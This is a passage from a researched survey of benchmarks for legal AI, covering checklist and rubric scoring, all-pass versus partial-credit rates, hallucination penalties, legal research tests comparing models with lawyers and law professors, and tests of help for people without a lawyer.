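|---|---|
| Basic information | Filing date; parties; class action or individual plaintiffs; type of counsel |
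| Legal foundation | Cause of action; statutory or constitutional basis; remedy sought |
| Judge | Name |
| Related cases | Consolidated cases; other related cases |
| Proceedings | Important filings; court rulings; reported opinions; trials; appeals |
| Decrees (court orders) | Significant terms; dates; duration |
| Settlements | Terms; date; duration; court enforcement; enforcement disputes |
| Monitoring | Name of monitor; monitor's reports |
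| Context | Factual basis |

A model fills in this form twice, once from the output and once from the expert-written summary, and copies out the text that supports each entry. It then compares the two forms. An item with a single value, such as the filing date, scores 1 if the values are the same, 0.5 if one contains the other and 0 if they differ. For items with several values, such as court rulings, the model pairs the entries that match. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated from all the values pooled, so the score for a case with twelve rulings and one judge depends far more on the rulings.

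No fixed form covers everything. In 78% of the expert summaries, Dou and colleagues found facts outside the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts. They therefore score these other facts separately, add a score for similarity of writing style, and combine the three:

score = 0.9 × [(1 − r) × checklist + r × other facts] + 0.1 × style

Here r is the share of the reference summary that the checklist does not cover, about 0.11 on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 12 models, scored 59.1 out of 100 on the checklist, 7.3 on other facts and 71.0 on style. With these averages, the formula gives 55.2, close to the published average of 55.4.

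The 100 test cases ran from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens each, and 83 of them dated from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always got the filing date right (0.97) but scored 0.12 or less on three settlement items. Only eight cases had settlement terms, so those low scores depend on very few summaries. Gemini's precision was 66.6 and its recall 55.3, and most of the other models also left out more than they got wrong. Length explains part of this, as it did with ROUGE, since Gemini's summaries averaged 476 words and the experts' 885. Newer models, or the same models asked for a longer summary, might do much better.

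To check the marking, four trained undergraduates, who were not required to have legal training, extracted the items from 40 summaries. Where three of them worked on the same summary, their agreement was 83.6 on the checklist scale. GPT-5's agreement with the human extractions was 72.2, and the best open model's was 69.2. GPT-5's figure may be slightly too high, because the annotators started from its extractions and corrected them. The best model matched the human majority on how two single values were related in 74% of 50 pairs, and GPT-5 did so in 57%. No model's kappa with the annotators exceeded 0.16 on style, so the style part of the score is mostly noise. The experiment did not include lawyers' opinions of whole summaries, so it is unknown whether a higher Gavel score means a more useful summary.

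Dou and colleagues also tried to fill in the form directly from the court documents, which would make the expert summary unnecessary. The best method reached only 46.9.

### LeMAJ and answers without a reference

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, also evaluate answers without a reference answer, but for the shorter task of answering questions about a single contract. The researchers, from the legal AI company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, first asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. The lawyers broadly described checking an answer piece by piece against the contract, then looking for omissions.

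LeMAJ has a model do the same. In one prompt, the model splits the answer into small units, called legal data points, and gives each a tag:

- correct, if it is accurate and relevant
- incorrect, if it contains an error or a hallucination
- irrelevant, if it is accurate but does not help to answer the question
- missing, for a point that the model adds because the answer should have included it

Two scores follow from the counts:

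correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

relevance = F1, with precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant) and recall = correct / (correct + missing)

In one of the paper's examples, an answer about payment terms makes three points: payment depends on a schedule in another document, invoices are due within 45 days, and the order form can override that deadline. The first two are tagged "correct" and the third "irrelevant". The supplier's right to suspend services for late payment, which the answer omits, is tagged "missing". Correctness is therefore 2 / 2 = 1, precision and recall are both 2 / 3, and relevance is 0.67.

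Many lawyers would dispute the third tag, since the order form can change the 45-day deadline. Tan and colleagues' rule for conditional sentences would have kept the exception attached to the deadline. If the exception counted as correct, precision would be 1, recall 3 / 4 and relevance 0.86, so one debatable tag changes relevance by almost 0.2. A false statement also does not lower relevance at all, so anyone using LeMAJ has to look at both scores.

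The researchers compared LeMAJ's scores with legal experts' scores on Robin AI's contract questions and on 170 LegalBench answers about contracts. The table gives the correlations, with the highest correlation for any other automatic measure in brackets.

| | Robin AI's questions | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.26 (0.16) | 0.70 (0.20) |
| Relevance | 0.37 (0.17) | 0.35 (0.25) |

LeMAJ did best in every comparison, but three of its four correlations are low. The fourth, 0.70, needs caution. The models had made so few errors on the LegalBench questions that the researchers added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers they had written themselves, and these errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. LeMAJ's correctness score fell in the same quarter-point band as the experts' for 95% of the answers in the first set and 88% in the second. Most answers were entirely correct, so a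 marker that gave every answer full marks would probably have done nearly as well.

Splitting answers into data points also helped reviewers agree on correctness. Two legal experts assessed 150 answers, once on a five-point scale and once by tagging each data point. With tagging, their agreement rose from 0.77 to 0.88 on correctness, but only from 0.53 to 0.54 on relevance. Some of the gain on correctness may come from the change of scale. Two reviewers who find no error both give a tagged answer a score of 1, but on a five-point scale one might choose 4 and the other 5.

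### How experts write a rubric

For a long memo, an expert usually writes the list as a rubric for that one task before any model attempts it. The largest public example is the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. LAB tests agents, models that work through a task in many steps, opening files and running programs as they go. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of practice, with more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task.

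Harvey divided matters that practising lawyers had handled into assignments that a partner might give to an associate. In one task, a fictional buyer is paying $458 million for a software company. The agent gets a short instruction and a folder that includes eight important contracts and some less relevant papers. It must find the clauses that a change of control would trigger and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 pass-or-fail criteria on nine legal issues. One criterion is whether the memo notes that a particular licence would stop being exclusive, and another is whether it adds up the total financial exposure.

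If each criterion has equal weight, an issue with nine criteria counts for more than twice as much as one with four, even if the second could stop the deal. A formatting requirement also counts as much as a dollar amount. The Pyramid method, an older way to set weights, has several people write reference summaries and weights each point by how many summaries include it. This depends less on one drafter's opinion, but it requires several experts for every task.

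Rubrics also contain mistakes. By November 2026, Harvey had removed 17 criteria from its 120 private test tasks because no agent could have met them, and had replaced a source document that did not fit its task. Vals AI, which runs LAB on those tasks, found that the model graders could not read tracked changes in Word files, so they could not properly mark criteria about edits to a contract.

A drafter can only list what they expect to matter, so a sound argument they did not think of earns no points, and a false statement that no criterion covers loses none. Thomson Reuters (2026), which has a rival benchmark, points out that an answer can cite a real authority that does not support its claim, and that pass-or-fail criteria can hide this. A drafter could add a criterion for each authority they expect, but not for those they don't. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026)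 adds that Harvey's own team and its research partners decided what counts as good legal work.

Guha (2026) makes the more basic objection that much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts can reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. His benchmark, *LegalBench2*, therefore ranks responses by having experts pick the better one from each pair.

*JudgmentBench* compared scoring with rubrics to choosing the better of two outputs. Practising attorneys used both methods to assess model-written outputs that the researchers had constructed at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. The rubric scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.15 with the intended quality order, while the pairwise choices reached 0.91 and took less than half the time.

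The difference was much smaller for single judgments. Pairwise choices matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The 0.91 figure is higher because it pools about 51 pairwise choices per task, or 17 for each of the three possible pairs. If each choice is independently right 67% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. One lawyer's preference is still a weak guide, and it does not show whether the better memo is good enough to send or what to fix in it. A rubric can help with both.

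### Criterion pass rate and all-pass rate

There are two common ways to turn a marked rubric into a score. The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria met, so it gives partial credit. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which an output meets every criterion. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports both for 120 private LAB tasks. On 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first with an all-pass rate of 27.1%, although it met 96.3% of the criteria.

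Simple arithmetic explains most of the gap. If an agent meets each criterion with probability p, and the criteria are independent, it meets all n of them with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.963 and n = 60, the average for the public tasks,

0.963⁶⁰ = 0.10

The table compares this prediction with the actual results for four models.

| Model | Criterion pass rate | Predicted all-pass rate (p⁶⁰) | Actual all-pass rate |
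|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 10% | 27.1% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 9% | 23.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 4% | 16.3% |

The actual rates are much higher because errors cluster in certain tasks. At 60 criteria per task, Gemini would have failed about 266 of the 7,200 criteria across 120 tasks. If those failures were spread randomly, only about 12 tasks would have none. But about 32 tasks had none, so the other 88 averaged about three failures each.

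One cause of clustering is that criteria depend on each other. An agent that never opens one of the contracts will fail every criterion about it. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If an agent meets 99% of the criteria on half of the tasks and 93.6% on the other half, its average is still 96.3%. But its all-pass rates are 55% and 2%, which average 28%, close to Gemini's result. Differences in rubric length have a similar effect, because short rubrics are much easier to pass in full. If half of the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 90, the prediction for Gemini would rise from 10% to 18%.

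Clustering also means that the two rates can rank models differently. Muse Ember met slightly fewer criteria than Wonder Full but passed more tasks. This difference could be chance, because with only 120 tasks the standard error is about four percentage points. Two model graders mark every task, and the published figure is the average of their all-pass rates, so Gemini's 27.1% represents 65 passes out of 240 and Muse Ember's 25.0% represents 60.

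Changes to the test can also make progress hard to follow. In Harvey's first results, published in May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of the tasks (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*). Much of the rise to 27.1% probably reflects better models, but some of it may come from repairs to the test. Under all-pass marking, one impossible criterion makes a whole task impossible. If the 17 impossible criteria that Harvey removed were all in different tasks, no agent could have passed more than 86% of the tasks before the repair.

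Neither set of results includes lawyers' scores, so it is unclear how bad 27% is. An associate with an independent 98% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all of them on only 30% of 60-criterion tasks.

### When a hallucination cancels the score

A criterion pass rate is much like recall, so an agent can raise it by writing more, and false statements usually don't lower it. Artificial Analysis, another company that evaluates models, added a penalty in its second version of the test.

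In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a task's score is the share of three model graders that mark every criterion as met. A check also compares every document the agent produces with the task's source files. A single "material" hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero. For example, a memo that satisfies two of the three graders gets two-thirds of a point, but it gets zero if it misstates the liability cap in a contract.

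| Model | Criterion pass rate | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 but scored less than half as much. If Muse Spark's hallucinations were scattered at random, only about 19% of its outputs would contain none (e^−1.68), so it could not have scored above about 19% even if it had met every criterion. Astra for Law had three or four material hallucinations in 120 tasks, so the hallucination penalty can have lowered its score by at most three percentage points.

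Artificial Analysis made the change after Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred. Artificial Analysis does not name the studies or give their figures. The closest published account is from November 2025, when Harvey described asking lawyers which of two outputs for the same task they preferred and why, without fixed criteria. It is unclear whether this was one of the studies behind the change. Such preferences also reflect only the hallucinations that lawyers notice, so they probably understate the harm from convincing ones.

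### Why the two leaderboards are not comparable

Vals AI warns against comparing the 27.1% and 20.8% scores, even though both companies use 120 private tasks from Harvey. Their methods differ greatly. Vals AI's score has no separate penalty for hallucinations. It runs the agents with Harvey's software, including tools for producing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and uses GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as graders. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 as graders. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) explains that the first version, launched in July, also used the company's own agent software, replaced Harvey's document tools with a simple tool for running code, and required exact file names.

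These choices change the order of the models. Wonder Full is seven points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Vals AI leaderboard and two points behind it on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The hallucination penalty is a likely reason, since Wonder Full had ten times as many material hallucinations, but the different tools and graders could also contribute. More reasoning also raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, from 8.1% at its medium setting to 15.0% at its maximum.

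Vals AI has changed how it calculates the criterion pass rate, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. It used to count a criterion as met only if both graders passed it, and now averages the two graders' pass rates. If each grader fails three of 60 criteria, with no overlap, the old rule gives 90% and the new one 95%.

### Is a memo with one omission a failure?

Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass marking with the example of a report that identifies eight of the ten risks in a deal. They argue that this report is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price, force the team to redo the analysis, or come to light after the deal closes. Partial credit would also reward an agent for meeting easy criteria, such as naming the parties, even if it missed the one clause that mattered.

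The objection to all-pass marking is that it gives a memo with a small omission the same zero as a blank page, although lawyers review drafts anyway and can fix it quickly. If Gemini's failed memos miss about three of 60 criteria, adding three sentences takes far less time than writing the memo. A memo also gets zero for a missing heading, even though that poses no risk to the deal.

However, omissions are as hard to find here as in extraction. Graders can use the rubric to spot them, but a lawyer with a real client has no rubric and may have to reread all eight contracts to find what the memo left out. The objection is therefore strong for faults visible in the memo itself, such as a missing heading or a table without a total, but weak for omissions that a reader can find only by checking the source documents.

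Software might make it easier to find facts missing from a summary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for summaries of sworn testimony. A model extracts facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers, and marks each one as present, partly present or missing in the summary. The lawyer then decides which facts to add. The paper does not test the design with lawyers, so the time saved is unknown. If the model overlooks a fact that the summary also omits, the lawyer gets no warning.

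Agents can fix some of the problems in their drafts themselves. Grupen and colleagues report that, in Harvey's results from May, the all-pass rate was 1.5 percentage points higher on average in runs where the agent checked its draft and then changed it. That is a large difference given that the best model's all-pass rate was 7.1%, although better agents may simply revise more often.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate, which counts outputs that miss no more than one or two criteria and contain no material hallucination. The measure is closer to what a reviewing lawyer needs, but it still gives every criterion equal weight. A firm that writes its own rubrics could instead mark a few criteria as essential, fail any memo that misses one of them, and give partial credit for the rest.

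## Answering legal questions and researching the law

Harvey's agents start with a folder that already contains the relevant documents. In legal research, a model has to find the statutes and cases itself, check that they are still good law, and work out which ones apply to the client's facts. An answer can read well even if the model gets one of these steps wrong.

### Five ways an answer can fail

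One sample question from Legal Research Bench, a test made by Vals AI, concerns a Virginia haulage company that needed two refrigerated trailers. The company chose the trailers and negotiated the specifications with a manufacturer. A finance company then bought them and leased them to the haulier for 60 months. Four months after delivery the compressors failed, and the manufacturer, which had given a two-year warranty, soon went bankrupt. The haulier has stopped paying rent. The task is to determine whether it is entitled to do so and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects.

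The answer to both questions is no. Virginia's commercial code treats the deal as a finance lease, so the haulier's promise to pay became irrevocable once it accepted the trailers, and the finance company gave no implied warranty of quality. A model could get this wrong, or get it right in a way that a lawyer could not use, through five kinds of error:

- Invented authority. The answer cites a Virginia decision that does not exist.
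- A real authority that does not support the claim. The answer cites section 8.2A-212 of the code to show that the finance company guaranteed the trailers. That section does create an implied warranty, but it begins with the words "Except in a finance lease".
- Outdated law. The answer relies on a rule that a legislature has repealed or a higher court has overruled.
- The wrong jurisdiction. The answer treats another state's law as binding. One model's published answer to this question quotes the Iowa Supreme Court, which is reasonable support because both states adopted the same uniform provisions, but the decision does not bind a Virginia court.
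- An omitted exception. Everything in the answer is true, but it does not mention that fraud by the finance company could give the haulier a defence.

A program can catch most invented cases by looking them up in a database, but someone has to read a cited section to check that it supports the answer. An omitted exception is the hardest error to notice because nothing in the answer is false.

Studies differ in which of these errors they count. "Hallucination" usually covers the first two, so a tool with a low hallucination rate may still often leave out exceptions.

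### The first hallucination rates

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four models about randomly chosen US federal cases. They checked the answers to simple questions, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion, against court records, and found that the models hallucinated between 58% of the time (GPT-4) and 88% of the time (Llama 2). Other questions, such as what the court held, had no ready-made reference answer, so the researchers asked the same question more than once and counted contradictions. This gives a minimum error rate, because a model can also repeat the same mistake.

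The models had to answer from memory, and most federal cases are obscure. The study therefore showed that nobody should use a model's memory as a case-law database, but it could not measure how often a tool with access to the cases would make mistakes.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025, preprint 2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 questions to commercial AI tools for legal research from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or the facts, or if it cited a source that did not support its claim. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a search tool.

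Some errors involved outdated law. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. Some questions contained a false premise. One asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case, although she was in the majority. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added more false details.

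A tool can have a low hallucination rate because it often declines to answer. Ask Practical Law AI had one of the lower rates but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. The researchers also deliberately chose many difficult questions, so the rates do not estimate how often lawyers would have encountered false answers in ordinary work. All these products have since changed, and the two studies are now most useful for their definitions.

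### Legal Research Bench

The newer test counts omissions as well as false statements. Fifteen practising attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed its 413 questions on US law. At least one attorney other than the writer reviewed each question. Each took about four attorney-hours to build and comes with a reference answer, a list of authorities and a rubric. The facts are invented so that models cannot recall the answer from a published case, and where the law might change, the answer is tied to a fixed date. The test leaves out questions on which attorneys could not agree, which excludes most questions about strategy and negotiation.

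The average rubric has 9.4 criteria, each worth one, two or three points. At least one three-point criterion covers the central conclusion. The main score is the all-pass rate.

A model works as an agent with five tools. It can search the web, search and read court opinions on the free database CourtListener, open other web pages, query the documents it has collected, and submit its answer. It has three hours per question, though 95% of runs finished within about 50 minutes.

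An answer also fails entirely if any web address it cites is invalid or leads to something other than the authority named. This source check is good for catching invented authorities, but much weaker for catching real ones that do not support the claim, because the link to section 8.2A-212 works whatever the answer says about that section. The rubric would catch such a mis-citation only if it affected one of the listed criteria.

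Vals AI ran 13 models released between February and June 2026 and graded their answers with a model it had tested against attorneys. The table shows results for five of the 13 models, with and without tools. Partial credit is the share of rubric points earned.

| Model | All-pass, with tools | Partial credit, with tools | All-pass, no tools | Partial credit, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 63.0% |
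| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 42.6% |

The ranking of the top models is uncertain. Each model answered each question once, and the leading models' scores have a standard error of 2.4 points. When the researchers compared each model with the next one in the ranking, question by question, only two of the 12 differences were statistically significant.

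#### Why answers failed

Across all 13 models, 27.2% of answers passed. Another 29.5% missed at least one three-point criterion, which usually means they got a central point wrong or left it out. A further 4.3% met every criterion but failed the source check. The remaining answers, about 39%, missed only criteria worth one or two points, such as a particular statute or controlling case.

The 4.3% includes only answers that passed the rubric but failed the source check, so it leaves out answers with bad citations that also failed the rubric. Dropping the source check would have raised the pass rate only from 27.2% to 31.5%. These models failed far more often because their answers were incomplete or wrong than because of broken citations alone.

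The trailer question shows how differently models can fail. Five of the 13 models answered it in full. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all verified, but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met every criterion but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never opened the case-law database and earned 76% of the points. All three received a final score of zero, although a lawyer would have had much less work to do on Claude's answer than on Grok's.

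Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, such as comparisons between states, conflicts between courts and overlaps between two sets of rules. Models passed 20.4% of these questions, compared with 29.9% of the rest. Longer rubrics do not explain the gap, since these questions had slightly fewer criteria on average.

Models passed 28.7% of the questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law, close to their overall rate. But such questions often prompt the model to check. A model is more likely to rely on an outdated rule when the question gives no hint of a change, and the benchmark does not measure that separately.

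Results also varied by area of law, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law, so the overall average is not a reliable guide for a firm that handles divorces.

#### What search adds

Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8's all-pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, but it still earned 63% of the points. This suggests it could supply much of the relevant law without looking it up, but seldom enough for a complete answer with the required authorities. Vals AI concludes that the strongest models lead because they find and read sources. This is probably right, but the models without tools also had to answer in a single step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. If their sources were checked the same way, they also had to supply web addresses from memory, and some answers may have failed for that reason alone.

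Models that searched more did not necessarily perform better. Claude Opus 4.8 made 29 tool calls per question on average, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and passed only 15.5%. Because this compares different models, it does not rule out that a given model would do better with more time.

Longer answers tended to score higher. The attorneys' reference answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's average about 2,320. More capable models may simply write longer answers, and GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words. But extra text raises scores under a rubric of this kind, as it does under Harvey's, and a lawyer has to read all of it.

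#### The November leaderboard

On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's leaderboard with 55.77%. The leaderboard uses only the 208 questions in the private test split, while the paper uses all 413. The choice of question set makes little difference, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.75% on the test split and 42.9% on the full set. Nearly all of the improvement since the paper's experiments therefore comes from newer models.

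Gemini passed 116 of the 208 questions, only one more than Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which each passed 115. Muse Spark took about five minutes and cost $0.59 per question, though, while Claude Fable 5.1 took nearly an hour and cost $23.06. Newer models do not always score higher. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42%, slightly below GPT-5.5 on the same split.

Family law is still the weakest area. The best model passed 10 of its 22 questions, compared with 24 of 30 in health law.

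### Research tools against practising lawyers

Legal Research Bench has no results for lawyers, but an earlier study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), does, and the lawyers came last. Three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered 200 questions contributed by US law firms. Vals AI later dropped one faulty question. Lawyers from a US firm received the same instructions and could use any research tool that did not involve generative AI. They had two weeks and, according to Legal Tech Monitor, spent an average of about 23 minutes per question.

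Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people scored each answer, with reference answers to help them, and a third checked every zero. They gave up to three points for accuracy, three for the authorities cited and two for presentation:

score = 50% × accuracy / 3 + 40% × authorities / 3 + 10% × presentation / 2

The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored between 78% and 81% and the lawyers scored 71%, according to Legal Tech Monitor.

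These percentages are average marks, not shares of correct answers. An answer gets two of the three points for accuracy if it reaches the right conclusion but contains minor errors or omissions, and two of the three for authorities if they are relevant but weaker than those in the reference. With full marks for presentation, such an answer scores 33.3 + 26.7 + 10 = 70%, about the lawyers' average. An answer can earn one of the three points for accuracy even if its errors make it unreliable as a whole.

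#### Where each side did better

The lawyers outscored the AI products on four of the ten question types. One question was whether California law lets a buyer undo the deal or recover triple damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognised the language of securities sales and scored 100%. The products scored between 3% and 80%, and some lost points because they treated it as a real estate question.

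On another question, whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% and every product scored at least 80%. The Commission generally has no power over purely charitable bodies, but there are exceptions, such as when a trade association serves its members' financial interests. The lawyers did not explain the exceptions and cited a case that the markers considered weak. This is the fifth kind of error in the list above.

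Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost many marks because they wrote short, direct answers that left out parts of the reference. The lawyers also received fewer scores of zero than the products did, so a reader who cares most about avoiding a completely wrong answer might prefer them despite their lower average. However, some of the products' zeros came from technical failures, which a user would notice at once.

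The published winning margins do not match the total scores. The products reportedly beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by 31 points on average, and lost the others by 9. If those figures covered all the questions, the products' overall lead would be 0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points, but the total scores differ by only seven or eight. The report may have calculated the margins on different subsets of answers, so the overall scores are safer to use.

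Access to legal databases seems to have helped with sources more than with accuracy. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the average of the three legal products, but its score for authorities was six points lower. Each question named the body of law to search, which helped all the tools find the right jurisdiction. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not fall.

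#### Who took part

Legal Tech Monitor reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and that vLex withdrew before publication. A vLex spokesperson said the benchmark did not suit enterprise tools. The rules let any vendor withdraw before publication, and Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one participant. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *There's No Free Benchmark* that companies can capture or weaken legal benchmarks. A right to withdraw creates one such risk, though it would not affect the lawyers' score. The study therefore supports a claim about four products in July 2025, when Vals AI collected the answers, not about legal research tools in general.

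### Law professors choose between answers

The comparison most favourable to the models comes from contracts courses. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors from 14 US law schools wrote questions like those students ask in office hours. The researchers chose 40, ten of each of four types: what a case or code provides, what a doctrine means, how the law applies to new facts, and whether a rule is good policy.

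Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. The instructions were to write for about three minutes without doing research. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions from memory, and NotebookLM, a Google product that mostly runs on the same model, also had the course casebook. The professors then compared pairs of answers without being told who or what had written them. They chose the one they would rather give a student and could mark either as harmful to learning. They never judged their own answers and could not declare a tie. They made 2,918 choices, some between the two AI systems.

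The AI answers beat the professors' answers 75% of the time. All 16 professors preferred the AI answers on average, though one did so only 56% of the time. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. Harm rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, and the best of them won about half of their comparisons with the two AI systems.

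The three-minute limit is realistic for a conversation after class, but it makes the result less surprising because the study compares a model's answer with a professor's quick reply rather than their best work. Longer answers also won more often. The researchers told the models to write about 90 words, the average length of the sample answers that professors submitted with their own questions, but the professors' three-minute replies may have been shorter. A statistical model based on length, structure, tone and similar features predicted some of the AI advantage but not all of it, so content probably mattered too.

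Salinas and colleagues also argue that the choices reflect a standard that the professors share. The evidence for this is strongest on policy questions. Two judges who each picked Gemini 76% of the time, but otherwise chose at random, would agree on 64% of pairs (0.76² + 0.24²). The professors agreed on about 77% of pairs for policy questions, but on only 65% to 68% in the other three groups, which is not much more than their common preference for Gemini would produce by itself.

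Nobody separately checked the answers against the law. A contracts professor will notice most errors in a 90-word answer on basic doctrine, but the answers did not have to cite authorities that a reader could look up. The sample may also be unusual, since only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part, and the participants came disproportionately from top-ranked schools.

Access to the casebook did not help. Even on questions answerable from the casebook, NotebookLM won only 42% of its comparisons with plain Gemini. First-year contract law is so widely discussed that the model's training data probably already covered it, and the extra text may have interfered with its answers. By contrast, search helped a lot in Legal Research Bench, where questions depend on particular provisions and cases and the answer has to cite them.

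### How models can beat lawyers and still fail most questions

The results look contradictory. AI products outscored lawyers in 2025, and professors preferred a model's answers to those of their colleagues. But in 2026, the best of the stronger models in the Legal Research Bench paper failed 57% of the questions.

Different marking methods explain most of the contradiction. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 would score 85% on Legal Research Bench, higher than any score in the 2025 study. The two percentages come from different rubrics, so they don't show how much better the newer model is. They do show that answers of similar quality can score near 80% with partial credit and near 40% without it. An answer that reaches the right conclusion but omits one authority loses a few points if partial credit is given and all of them if it isn't.

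The studies also asked different kinds of questions. A professor's reply to a student needs a clear explanation of one doctrine. The 2025 study included some demanding questions but also simple searches, such as the new thresholds in a named financial regulation, on which every participant scored at least 98%. A typical question in Legal Research Bench has invented facts, six sources and nine or ten criteria, so an answer has more to leave out. Models passed 41.8% of the questions with six or fewer criteria, but only 15.2% of those with 13 or more.

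The low scores are hard to interpret without a lawyer baseline, because a 43% pass rate would be alarming if competent lawyers passed 90% but impressive if they passed 30%. Since four hours went into each question, a lawyer with 23 minutes would probably miss many criteria, as the lawyers in the 2025 study did on the trade commission question. Until someone tests lawyers on the same questions with the same tools and time limit, Legal Research Bench can show that a model's answers need checking, but not whether lawyers' answers would need less checking.

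Salinas and colleagues similarly attribute the contrast with Dahl's and Magesh's findings to three differences. Their study measured experts' preferences instead of accuracy against a fixed answer, included a human comparison, and used models that reason before answering. The first two points are convincing. The third is plausible, but newer models differ from those of 2023 and 2024 in many ways, and the professors' study did not isolate the effect of reasoning in its human comparisons.

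### Help for people without a lawyer

Many people with legal questions have no lawyer to ask instead of a model. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or inadequate help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Legal aid organisations turned away 49% of requests.

In November 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published a test of how well 23 models serve as a first contact for such people. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports the results for 252 scenarios, which were developed with legal-aid experts and set in six states. GPT-5 simulated the person with the problem. The model under test could search the web and ask follow-up questions, and an automated grader then scored the conversation against rubrics written by experts.

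The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for directing the person to a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group or a court's self-help centre. For 21 of the models, at least 70% of the final answers included a national directory. A directory is accurate, but the person still has to work out which of the listed organisations serves their area and takes their kind of case.

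Qwen 3.8 Max had the best overall score, 76.37%, and the next two models were within the margin of error. All 23 models fell short of the 80% that Vals AI set for a dependable first contact. That threshold is a judgment. The score is again an average over criteria, so it cannot show how many people would have received everything they needed. The test also did not track anyone's later dealings with a lawyer or a court. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) has a similar top score, 75.44%, which Claude Fable 5.1 held as of 28 October on 262 expert-written questions.

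A simulated client may also be easier to help than a real one. GPT-5, playing the client, can answer a follow-up question clearly, while a real tenant may be embarrassed or frightened and not know which letter from the landlord matters. Lou and Shin's concern about tidy benchmark questions applies here too, although a conversation gives the model a chance to ask for missing facts. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, describes a more direct test of this skill, which uses 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law to test whether 19 models can recognise ambiguity as well as reason about the law. A person without a lawyer may benefit more from a model that notices a decisive fact is missing than from one that correctly explains more of the statute.

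## How well law students and lawyers review

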